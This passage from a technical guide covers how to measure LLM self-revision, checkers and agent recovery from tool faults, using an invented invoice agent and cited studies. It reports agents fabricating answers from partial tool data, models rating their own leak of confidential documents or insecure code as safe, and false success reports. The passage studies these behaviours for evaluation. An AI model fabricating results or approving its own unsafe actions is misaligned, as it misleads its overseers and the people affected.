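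Within BBEH, Stav and colleagues also had two other language models rate each kind of task for how easily an answer can be checked. Revision helped more on the tasks rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). This agrees with the exception that Kamoi and colleagues found in 2024 for tasks where checking is much easier than solving. For many such tasks, though, a company can use a short program instead of a model to check answers. A program can check without error whether a satisfiability answer is correct or whether an invoice's lines add up to its total.

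The scoring also differs between studies. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) points out that Self-Refine's large gains came on tasks that depend on preference. GPT-4's dialogue scores before and after revision add up to 100%, as they would if judges were choosing between the two versions. A preference vote doesn't establish whether a draft was wrong, so it can't be used to calculate a correction rate or a corruption rate.

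These differences explain most of the disagreement. Revision tends to help when many first answers are wrong, when answers are easy to check, or when the reviser receives reliable outside information. It tends to make answers worse when a model is already right most of the time and has to find its few errors by the same reasoning that produced them.

Stronger models belong mostly to the second group, because they start with more right answers. Li argues in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that they are also worse at correcting the errors they do make. On 500 school mathematics problems, DeepSeek, the strongest of three older models, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148 (29%). The claim is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to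 35%, a range that includes the rates of the other two models. Each model was also tested on a different set of problems, the ones it had got wrong, and the few that DeepSeek got wrong were probably harder.

The effect of the starting accuracy is much more certain. DeepSeek started at 94% accuracy, where revision that corrects 17% of wrong answers breaks even only if it spoils no more than 1.1% of right ones. GPT-3.5 started at 66% and, at its own correction rate, could spoil up to 13.6% and still break even. Li retried only the wrong answers, so nobody knows how many right ones these models would have spoiled.

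### Repeated rounds

If one round of revision helps, it seems natural to run another. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, model this with two states, right and wrong. In each round, a wrong output becomes right with probability c, and a right output becomes wrong with probability γ. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, had earlier used the same kind of model. If p is the accuracy before a round, the accuracy after it is

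p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c

With constant rates, accuracy approaches c / (c + γ), the point at which each round spoils as many outputs as it corrects. Each round closes a fraction c + γ of the remaining distance, so as long as c + γ is below 1, accuracy gets closer to that point without passing it. If the first two rounds raised accuracy and a third lowers it, the rates must have changed.

They usually have reason to change. For the 2,000 invoices, constant rates predict 20 wrong entries after one round, 9.7 after two and 7.9 after three. On paper, a second round would bring the agent within its limit of ten. However, 14 of the 20 entries that are still wrong have already survived one revision, perhaps because the scan is illegible, and a second attempt is likely to do worse on them than the first did on the original 80. An audit of every round might find this instead (the figures are again invented):

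| Round | Wrong before | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 66 | 6 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 6 | 21 |

The corruption rate hardly changes, but the correction rate falls from 82.5% to 40% and then to 17%, so the third round makes things worse.

Some evidence supports this pattern. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which studied repeated program repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that whether a program recovers depends overwhelmingly on the task. If so, early rounds fix the tasks that can be fixed and leave mostly the others for later rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that when models judged for themselves which answers to revise, they failed to recognise right answers and broke more than they fixed over several rounds.

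Reitich tested whether rates from separate steps can be combined to predict final accuracy. Mistral solved each problem again with access to Llama's solution, and Qwen then checked Mistral's answer and replaced it if necessary. For one group of problems, the prediction was off by 12 percentage points when each step's rates were pooled across kinds of problem. Using separate rates for each kind reduced the error to 2 points.

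Wu and colleagues report a milder case. Their system scored 58.4% without correction, and 73.4%, 78.2%, 79.8% and 79.6% with at most one, two, three and four rounds of it. The first three gains shrink by about two thirds each time, much as expected with constant rates. On that pattern, the fourth round should have added half a point, but the score fell by 0.2 points. The shortfall is about three of the 440 tasks, which is too few to show that the fourth round did any harm, though it clearly wasn't worth running.

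Liu and Meng's stopping rule is to continue only while c / γ is greater than p / (1 − p), the break-even condition applied to the current accuracy. Before the third round of the invoice example, there are 110 right entries for each wrong one, but the correction rate in that round is only 55 times the corruption rate, so the agent should stop after two rounds. The agent cannot apply this rule while it works because it does not know which entries are right, so the company has to set the number of rounds beforehand from an audit that measures each round separately. The rule only finds the point of lowest error, which in the example still leaves 18 of 2,000 invoices wrong. To reduce that number, the company would have to escalate more invoices or find a better check.

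In Liu and Meng's experiments, repeated revision raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by 3.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, while o4-mini stayed level. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. A corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that didn't, but this threshold is specific to the models and questions tested. At 99% initial accuracy, for example, a mechanism with that corruption rate has to correct about half of all errors to break even.

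Liu and Meng's most useful result for a developer is that asking GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything cut its corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The loss had come from spoiled answers, and once those stopped, revision corrected almost nothing. They conclude that prompts can prevent the damage, but that real gains probably require training.

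### Comparisons that mislead

If an experimenter tells the system which answers are right, the system can't spoil any of them. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4 revised only its wrong answers, and the score rose from 191 to 195 instead of falling to 183. Reitich points out that this determines all four counts, since the model corrected four answers and spoiled none. In the invoice audit, revising only the wrong entries would hide the six spoiled ones and lower the residual error rate from 1.0% to 0.7%.

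Such experiments can still set an upper bound on the gain from revision. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026), small models saw the right answers to questions they had got wrong, wrote themselves hints that did not reveal those answers, and then tried the questions again with the hints. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, even though the models had no correct answers of their own to spoil. Models that gain so little with this help are unlikely to do better without it.

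The problem is subtler when the experimenter chooses the best round afterwards. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its errors in a single attempt and 68% in the best of up to three rounds of checking and re-solving. A deployed system has to choose a round without knowing which one was best, so it may not reach 68%.

Revision also takes more computation than a single answer, so a fair comparison gives the baseline the same amount. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight solutions to each problem, put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, and then took a majority vote. A small Qwen model scored 58.0% on a set of mathematics problems this way, compared with 29.4% for a majority vote over eight unrevised solutions. But the revised version needs 104 calls to the model per problem (8 first drafts and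 96 revision steps), while the plain vote needs 8.

Bilal and colleagues count the computation separately and argue that more samples would help little, because extra solutions mostly repeat the same few ideas. They may well be right, given the size of the gap. A vote over about 100 unrevised solutions would test this directly.

A better first prompt sometimes improves accuracy about as much as revision does. In CorrectBench, asking models to reason step by step, with no revision, gave 92.0% on GSM8K, compared with 91.7% for Self-Refine and 92.2% for the best correction method. Tie and colleagues also note that step-by-step prompting compares well in accuracy and efficiency. But it did worse than the plain prompt on other test sets, including GPQA, so the company has to compare prompting with revision on its own task.

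An average over easy and hard items can hide a group on which revision fails. For example, when Qwen chose between two answers to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems, overall accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.0%, but accuracy on the 134 problems with six or more sentences fell from 53.7% to 51.5%. Reitich found this group only after trying six ways of dividing the problems, so the drop may be a coincidence.

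The invoice audit might look like this when the company separates printed invoices from handwritten ones:

| | Printed | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 1,900 | 100 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 40 |
| Corrected | 38 | 28 |
| Spoiled | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong after | 2 (0.1%) | 18 (18%) |

Revision helps in both groups, but the handwritten invoices account for almost all the remaining errors. If the company sends all 100 of them to a clerk who makes mistakes on 2%, the total falls to about four wrong invoices in 2,000, well within the limit. This uses the whole 5% escalation budget. The company would not have found this solution from the pooled figures.

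The pooled rates also predict poorly when the mix of invoices changes. If the share of handwritten invoices doubles to 10% and the agent revises them itself, the separate rates predict 38 wrong invoices in 2,000. The pooled rates predict only 26, even if the company knows the new unaided error rate. Reitich measured the same effect with arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. When the mix stayed the same, pooled rates predicted accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points on average. When he gave all the weight to a single level, their average error rose to 7.1 points, while rates measured separately for each level had an average error of 3.8 points. Rates for smaller groups are less certain, so a company should separate only groups whose share is likely to change or whose errors are likely to differ.

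### Models that revise before they answer

To audit a reasoning model, an auditor needs the model's answer from before it revised, but the model revises before the user sees anything. The auditor can grade the first candidate answer in the chain of thought, as Kang and colleagues did in *First Try Matters*. An auditor with access to the raw chain can also cut it off after the first candidate and make the model answer immediately. For an agent, the simplest way to capture the earlier answer is to log each draft entry before the agent posts it.

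None of these methods is perfect. The first candidate answer in a reasoning chain may be a trial value that the model would never have submitted, and counting it as an error inflates the correction rate. Some providers show only a summary of the chain, which may leave out early candidates. Comparing results with reasoning switched on and off is easier, but these are two different procedures, and the comparison does not show how later reflection affected a particular answer.

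Kang and colleagues found that very few reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one, but most reflections followed an answer that was already right, so this share is not a correction rate. The gain in accuracy after the first candidate is a better guide to that rate. If a model's first candidates were right 80% of the time and later reflection added 2 percentage points, a gain within the range they measured, reflection must have corrected at least 10% of the wrong candidates, and more if it also spoiled some right ones. Later reflection can therefore be useful even though most of it changes nothing.

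The choice of "before" answer matters for deciding whether to add a round of revision after the model has finished reasoning, but not for the verdict on adequacy, because the residual error rate depends only on the system's final output. For that decision, the "before" answer is the model's finished answer, and the evidence for a further round is weak. Tie and colleagues found little change for DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, although another, QwQ, improved on most of their question sets. In the experiments by Stav and colleagues, Google's Gemini Pro models gained between one and three points on the question sets and satisfiability problems, while most of the smaller models gained far more on the satisfiability problems. A reasoning model that finishes with 96% of invoices right has 24 right entries for each wrong one, and its own checks have already missed the wrong ones.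 The company should audit another pass of the same kind separately before adding it.

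## Testing whether a checker catches the system's own errors

A mechanism can repair or escalate only the errors its checker rejects. In the audit of 2,000 invoices, 14 of the 80 initial errors survived revision, but the counts don't show whether the checker accepted those entries or rejected them and the repair failed. To find out, the company has to score the checker's verdicts separately from the repairs.

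### Why overall accuracy is misleading

Suppose a checker accepts every invoice. The agent gets 96% of them right, so the checker's verdicts are 96% accurate, although it never catches an error. A much more useful checker can score lower. The table compares three invented checkers on 10,000 invoices, 400 of them wrong:

| Checker | Overall accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
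|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 96.0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Catches most errors but raises false alarms | 95.8% | 10% | 4% | 93% |
| Checker from the invented month | 98.7% | 7.5% | 1% | 95.8% |

Overall accuracy gives the correct invoices 24 times as much weight as the incorrect ones, so catching every error instead of none raises it by only four percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts and the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. A checker that accepts everything scores 50%, the same as one that flips a coin.

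Balanced accuracy is useful for comparing checkers, but it treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, so the company needs to know both rates. If the second checker's rates were reversed, to 4% false acceptance and 10% false rejection, its balanced accuracy would still be 93%. It would miss 16 errors instead of 40 but reject 960 correct invoices instead of 384, and the clerk can take only 500 in total.

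Measuring the false acceptance rate requires reviewing outputs that the checker accepted. A clerk who handles only rejected invoices will see the checker's false alarms but none of the errors it missed.

### Where the work stands in the conversation

A language model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's own. Two studies put the same piece of work sometimes in a user turn and sometimes in a model turn.

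Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors either in the model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message. The simplest of the three test sets has items such as "1 + 1 = 3". The other two contain mathematics solutions with several steps, one set with errors that another model inserted and the other with errors that language models had really made. Tsui counted how often the model reached the right final answer in each position and calculated

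blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 65.2% of the school mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message, but only 1.9% when it was in the model's own answer. This relative drop of 97% is the model's blind spot. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models, none of them running in a reasoning mode.

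These models could correct many of the errors but usually didn't when the error was in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut this blind spot by 89.3% on average. A stricter definition, which counts only errors that a checker accepts however often it is asked, would therefore exclude most of Tsui's blind spots. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself. Training Llama further on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

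Adding "Wait" may also make the system change some right answers to wrong ones. This test can't detect that, because every item contains an error.

The blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and small or absent in the reasoning models that Tsui tested. The 64.5% figure therefore probably doesn't describe current frontier systems, which generally reason before they answer. It may still apply to a small model that a company runs with reasoning switched off to save money.

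In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) explicitly asked models to judge their own work. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch (a proposed change to a program) and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. The program's tests then showed whether the patch worked. The model gave its rating in the same response as the patch, in the next turn, or in a fresh context where the patch appeared in the user's message.

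They used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose four good patches get 9, 8, 8 and 6, and two bad ones get 7 and 3. The good patch has the higher rating in seven of the eight possible good-bad pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Perfect separation gives 1 and random ratings give 0.5.

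When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the following turn and 0.89 in the same response. Out of every 100 pairs of one working and one non-working patch, the ratings put 1 in the wrong order in the fresh context and 11 in the same response. Compared with the fresh context, ratings rose most for patches that didn't work. Telling the model who had written a patch made little difference, typically half a point or less, so the effect seems to come from where the patch appears in the conversation, not from what the model is told about its author.

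The shift can be dangerous when a rating decides whether an action goes ahead. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared in their own turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

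A test on another model's work would often miss this. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in every position. Suppose the invoice company tests its checker on another model's entries and decides to post every entry rated 8 or higher. If the agent then rates its own faulty entries two points higher in use, the company will post errors that would have scored 6 or 7 in the test.

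Tsui found a large effect even with planted errors, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that the effect often disappeared when another model had written the code. The tasks probably explain the difference. Tsui's models continued an answer that contained an error, without being asked to check it. Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating, which may be enough to make a model examine work it doesn't recognise as its own.

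The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are more than a year old, and the conversations were short. The size of the effect in current models is uncertain, but moving the work to a fresh context takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

### Errors that the checker shares with the producer

A fresh context doesn't help if the checker misreads the evidence in the same way as the producer. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a test framework called VeriMap. Six models answered questions about medical images from five data sets, and each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context.

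On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. (The paper calls this the false positive rate because it counts acceptance as positive. In studies that count finding an error as positive, a false positive is a false alarm.) Medical images seem especially hard. In a smaller comparison, five models' rates of accepting wrong answers were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

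The team then had every model judge the wrong answers of all six models without telling it who had written them, which produced 122,364 verdicts. The analysis accounted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how plausible its errors look to all the models. Each model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with the odds of accepting a wrong answer 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had produced it.

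Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a checker accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models, the odds are 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 gives an acceptance rate of about 78% for its own errors, and multiplying by 8.5 gives about 93%.

Part of this may be a general preference for familiar-looking answers. To test that, Jin and colleagues had the models judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The models favoured their own answers in both groups, but by 7 points more on average when the answers were wrong. The difference varied widely between models.

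Another experiment suggests that many of these errors come from an inability to read the image. The models retried 1,503 questions they had got wrong, without seeing their earlier answers. They got 8% right, gave the same or a compatible wrong answer to 76%, and made a different or unclear error on the rest. A model that repeats a mistake when it starts afresh is unlikely to notice it when checking.

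In one of its smaller tests, the team took 68 yes-or-no questions that the model Phi-4 had answered both ways at different times, and asked it to check each answer separately. Phi-4 accepted both "yes" and "no" for 63 of the questions. A company could easily copy this test without knowing the right answers, because at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

All six models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and their verdicts were wrong almost half the time. Frontier models are much larger and may accept far fewer errors, so the 71% figure is a poor guide to them. The same design would work for testing them.

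### Telling the two causes apart

Position and shared errors need different remedies, so it helps to know how much each contributes. Tsui provides some evidence from errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so position accounted for at least that share. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, but this experiment can't establish that.

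The invoice company can measure both effects with the 80 wrong entries from its audit. Suppose it tests a weaker checker, the agent's own model. It accepts 36 of the 80 when they stand in the agent's conversation and 24 in a fresh context, so position accounts for 12 missed errors. To investigate the other 24, the company brings in a second model, collects 80 of that model's errors as well, and has both models check both sets in a fresh context (the figures are invented):

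| Checker | Agent's errors accepted | Second model's errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own model | 24 of 80 (30%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Second model | 12 of 80 (15%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

As in VeriMap, each model accepts more of its own errors than the other model does. If the agent's model were just too lenient, it would accept more errors than the second model in both columns. Using the second model to check the agent would cut missed errors from 24 to 12. The remaining 12 may come from invoices that neither model can read, in which case a third model might not help much.

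### Turning an answer into something the checker can observe

Jin and colleagues also tried to improve the checker without using another model. Their method, MirageCheck, looks again at answers that the ordinary check has accepted. It tries to make each answer falsifiable, which means finding an observation that could show it to be wrong. Applied to the invoice on which the agent entered 21 cartons instead of 12, it would work like this:

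1. The model reads the invoice again without seeing the entry and gets 12.
2. A step that sees both numbers but not the scan turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as "Which digit comes first in the quantity field?"
3. The same model, in a fresh context, sees only the scan and the question, and writes down what it observes.
4. A final step compares this note with 12 and 21, in random order and without knowing which one the agent entered. If the note supports 12, the mechanism withdraws its acceptance.

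The second reading doesn't count as a vote against the first. It only shows the mechanism where to look.

MirageCheck reduced false acceptance from 71.0% to 44.8% on average across the six models. The resulting rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best competing method, although the same paper elsewhere gives the difference as 19.4 points. MirageCheck also stopped accepting many correct answers. On one data set, false acceptance fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, while false rejection rose from 14.8% to 31.4%.

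MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%. Greater strictness alone does not explain the improvement, because accuracy fell to 55.3% when the team withdrew the same number of acceptances at random. The method needed about nine model calls per answer, but using nine calls for repeated ordinary checks did not reduce false acceptance as much.

Error rates like these would be far too high for the invoice agent. The checker would accept 161 of the 400 wrong entries and reject about 3,000 of the 9,600 correct ones.

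Better checking also did little to correct wrong answers. Jin and colleagues let the models revise their answers over five rounds, using the checker's verdicts as feedback. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the ordinary checker and stayed at 41.3% with MirageCheck. MirageCheck prevented the decline, but the same model still had to produce the revised answers, and it rarely found better ones.

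In a further experiment, relevant evidence improved models' verdicts and irrelevant evidence did not. Five models judged statements about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Without extra information, they gave the right verdict in 48% of attempts. This rose to 57% when they were told the coordinate that settled the question, but was 44% when they were told the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. For an invoice, the relevant evidence would be the quantity on the purchase order. Even with the decisive fact, the models failed in 43% of attempts, so a company should test whether its checker uses the evidence it receives.

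### Which errors are hardest to catch

The false acceptance rate also depends on which model made the errors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge solutions from all 15. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

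Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes. Stronger models make fewer of these, but they might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which leaves few visible signs of the error for a checker to notice.

An upgrade can therefore make the overall result worse. In the invented month, the checker accepted 30 of 400 wrong entries, or 7.5%. If a better agent made 200 errors but the checker accepted 30% of them, it would miss 60. The company has to remeasure the false acceptance rate whenever it changes the agent's model, even if the checker stays the same.

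Hard problems make checkers reject more right answers, partly because a checker often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is checking. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the checker's own solution in 39% of false rejections on hard problems. More capable checkers were generally better, but on hard mathematics problems their balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%.

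The models in the main experiments, GPT-4o and open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, are much weaker than today's best models. The effect of producer strength also appeared in reasoning models and a larger Qwen model, which makes it more likely to hold today. But current checkers are stronger too, and the study can't show whether they have improved enough to make up for errors that are harder to catch.

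Some kinds of error are harder to notice than others, for people as well as models. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's explanation of a moral judgment about a scene. Some explanations contained a planted error. Participants flagged 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those that left out an important step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations, so the flagging rate for omissions was only about 24 percentage points higher than for explanations with no error.

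Models showed the same pattern when they did the task. Omissions were the most common error in the unedited explanations of six image models, so a test with equal numbers of each error type would make a checker look better than it is. The percentages come from online workers who each judged a single explanation, based on reasoning from an old model, GPT-4V, so they don't predict how well an accounts clerk or a frontier model would do. The difference between error types is easier to generalise, because a reader can see a contradiction in the text but has to know what should be there to notice an omission.

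On an invoice, the agent might overlook a handwritten note that deducts €200 for returned goods. Every figure in the entry could still look reasonable. A checker is more likely to find this error if it starts with the scan, lists everything that affects the payment, and then looks for each item in the entry.

### A test protocol

The invoice company could test its checker as follows:

1. Run the agent on a random sample of real invoices and save every entry before the checker sees it. Errors by another model or an earlier version are not the agent's own errors.
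2. Have clerks work out the right entries from the scans without seeing the agent's version. Keep these reference answers where neither the agent nor the checker can find them, which rules out the accounts database if the checker can search it.
3. Run the checker with the same model, prompt, tools and conversation history as in use. Then repeat the test in a fresh context to see how many errors the checker misses because of position.
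4. Count false acceptances among the wrong entries and false rejections among the right ones, and break both down by type of error or invoice.
5. Plant errors only for types that are too rare to appear in the sample, such as forged bank details. Put them where the agent's own errors would appear and report the results separately. Faults in the agent's tools need a different test.

The reference answers have to be very accurate when errors are rare. Suppose the clerks mistakenly mark 1% of the 1,920 right entries as wrong. This adds 19 false errors to the 80 real ones. A checker that misses six real errors and correctly accepts the 19 right entries will appear to miss 25 of 99 errors, or 25% instead of 7.5%. The clerks can fix this by rechecking those 25 entries.

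An expert who regraded 100 answers for Jin and colleagues agreed with their automatic grader on 98. That agreement rate is high enough for grading models that get more than half their answers wrong, but not for grading an agent with a 4% error rate.

For the 80 wrong entries in the audit, the breakdown might look like this (again with invented figures):

| Type of error | Wrong entries | Accepted by the checker |
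|---|---|---|
| Misread amount or quantity | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong cost centre | 24 | 1 |
| Missing line, discount or deduction | 16 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 6 (7.5%) |

Of the 14 errors that survived, the checker missed six, and the other eight were caught but not repaired successfully. These two problems need different fixes. Most of the errors the checker missed were omissions. If new suppliers with longer invoices doubled the number of omissions, the overall miss rate of 7.5% would predict about seven missed errors in 2,000 invoices. Using separate miss rates for omissions and other errors would predict 11, which exceeds the company's limit of ten even before counting failed repairs. The rate for omissions is based on only 16 entries, so the company should collect more of them before relying on that forecast.

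## Testing recovery from tool failures and mistaken actions

So far, the invoice agent's errors have been in entries it could still change. But if it pays a supplier €1,224 twice, correcting its records won't bring the money back. The agent may not even detect the duplicate payment, because the tools it uses can fail and leave it with missing or false information. An audit of ordinary invoices will contain few such failures, so the company has to cause some on purpose in a test copy of its systems.

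### Loud failures, silent failures and unknown outcomes

A loud failure produces an error message, such as "permission denied". A silent failure produces a normal-looking result that is wrong. For example, the purchase-order system might return 20 of an order's 35 lines, or yesterday's version of a record. An action has an unknown outcome if the connection breaks after the agent sends it but before a reply arrives.

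Agents notice a tool failure much more reliably when the tool returns an error message than when it returns a plausible wrong value. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, and made one tool call go wrong in each faulty run. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms.

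Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed fewer tool failures than non-reasoning models from the same families. All six models tested are smaller or older than today's best, so the gap may be narrower now. For the Claude Haiku 4.5 pair, Kraishan also added an instruction to check every tool result, but detection hardly changed.

### How to run a fault-injection test

Fault injection means making a component fail on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. The invoice company could do it as follows:

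1. Choose faults from records of real incidents, such as support tickets and error logs.
2. Place a small program between the agent and its tools. It passes most calls through unchanged and delays, blocks or alters the others.
3. Vary how long each fault lasts. A retry may get past a brief outage, but not a withdrawn permission.
4. Run the same tasks several times through the same program with no faults.
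5. Score the final state of the test accounts, meaning which entries and payments exist, instead of the agent's account of what it did.

The fault-free runs matter because agents don't behave identically each time. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched a fault-free run almost as often, 59.6% of the time. Removing a tool was the only fault that clearly reduced agreement, to 39.9%.

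The company should also log whether each fault occurred, because an agent that never calls the broken tool hasn't recovered from anything.

Scoring the final state avoids relying on reports of success, which can be false, or on judges that reward plausible answers. In one experiment, a model judge gave an agent 9.8 out of 10 for task fulfilment even though the agent had converted units from memory without using its tools.

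If the agent acts on a false result, the company needs to know whether the agent had already seen evidence against it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault in which an airline's system reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves the reservation as it was. Across all the faults tested, the agent relied on the false information in 44 runs where contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27. The agent needs an extra lookup before it acts if it hasn't seen the evidence, but a better way of using the evidence if it has.

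### How well agents recover

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) ran 1,280 trials in simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping systems, and scored the final state in each trial. Some trials used a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and others used Reflexion, which also writes itself notes after failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%).

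Gupta suggests that self-reflection may make the effects of faults worse, but the sample is so small that the difference of 14 percentage points could easily be chance. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old. The result is still a reason to test a reflection step under faults before adopting it.

A larger experiment used faults modelled on incident reports. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between agents and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They ran 25 tasks three times with each combination of two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions (no injector, an injector that passed everything through, and an injector that caused faults), for 1,350 runs. With faults, the mean task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

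Over 90% of the faults in their mix were permanent, and each task had only one tool server, so even a perfect agent probably could not have finished some tasks. The drop in scores shows how much damage such faults do, but it does not measure how often agents fail when recovery is possible.

The two models were the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The larger one kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and it finished fewer of the faulty runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%). The uncertainty is wide enough that a modest benefit from size is still possible, but a company shouldn't assume that a larger model will recover better.

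### Silent failures and a monitor that checks tool outputs

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks involving real files and databases, with nine types of fault. Every task had an alternative route to the right answer. Over 2,100 runs with faults, the agents gave the right answer 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 6% to 26% of the time. In the remaining runs, they admitted failure or gave no result.

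The type of fault affected the outcome more than the model did. When a tool denied permission, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure, but 38.3% ended in a fabricated answer when the tool returned only part of the data. In one run, an agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000, although the true total was $48,750. The agents rarely repeated a call that had returned damaged data, presumably because they had no sign that it was damaged.

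Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that compares the agent's answer with what the tools returned. Ordinary code checks whether the main numbers in the answer appear in any tool output, and recalculates totals from the retrieved rows. A stronger model checks whether the agent has answered the wrong question, and intervenes during the run once an error has appeared. The monitor sends a suspect answer back to the agent for revision instead of blocking it.

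With the monitor, right answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version, which only asked a model whether each answer was fabricated, rejected almost as many right answers as wrong ones.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total calculated from half the rows is consistent with the half that the agent received, so the check needs information from outside the damaged result to catch the error. The purchase-order system could send the number of lines along with the lines, and a program could stop the agent whenever that number doesn't match the number of lines received.

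### Idempotency and the payment sent twice

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but sending an instruction to pay €1,224 is not, because sending it twice pays €2,448.

An idempotency key makes a payment instruction safe to repeat. The agent attaches a unique identifier to the payment, and the bank stores the identifier with the result. If the same identifier arrives again, the bank returns the stored result without sending the money again.

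The retry must use the same key as the first attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a scheme that calculates the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a time period. If a retry recalculated the key after that period ended, the bank would treat the retry as a new payment. It is safer to create the key once and save it before the first attempt, so that it also survives a crash.

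Preventing a second payment doesn't show whether the first one went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested the software around an agent by replaying 96 recorded model responses while crashing the software at chosen points. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, each of three simpler versions repeated the action 117 times, while the full version never repeated it.

Xu then switched off reconciliation, the step in which the software checks the target system to find out what happened. No duplicates appeared, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had taken place. With this setup, a company would avoid paying the supplier twice but might not know whether it had paid at all.

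The full version also ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one. When Xu made evidence storage fail, the full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The trials reuse only 24 cases, and Xu built both the software and the target system, so the rates are weak evidence about other systems, though the distinction between avoiding duplicates and knowing the outcome applies anywhere.

### When the accounting system times out after posting

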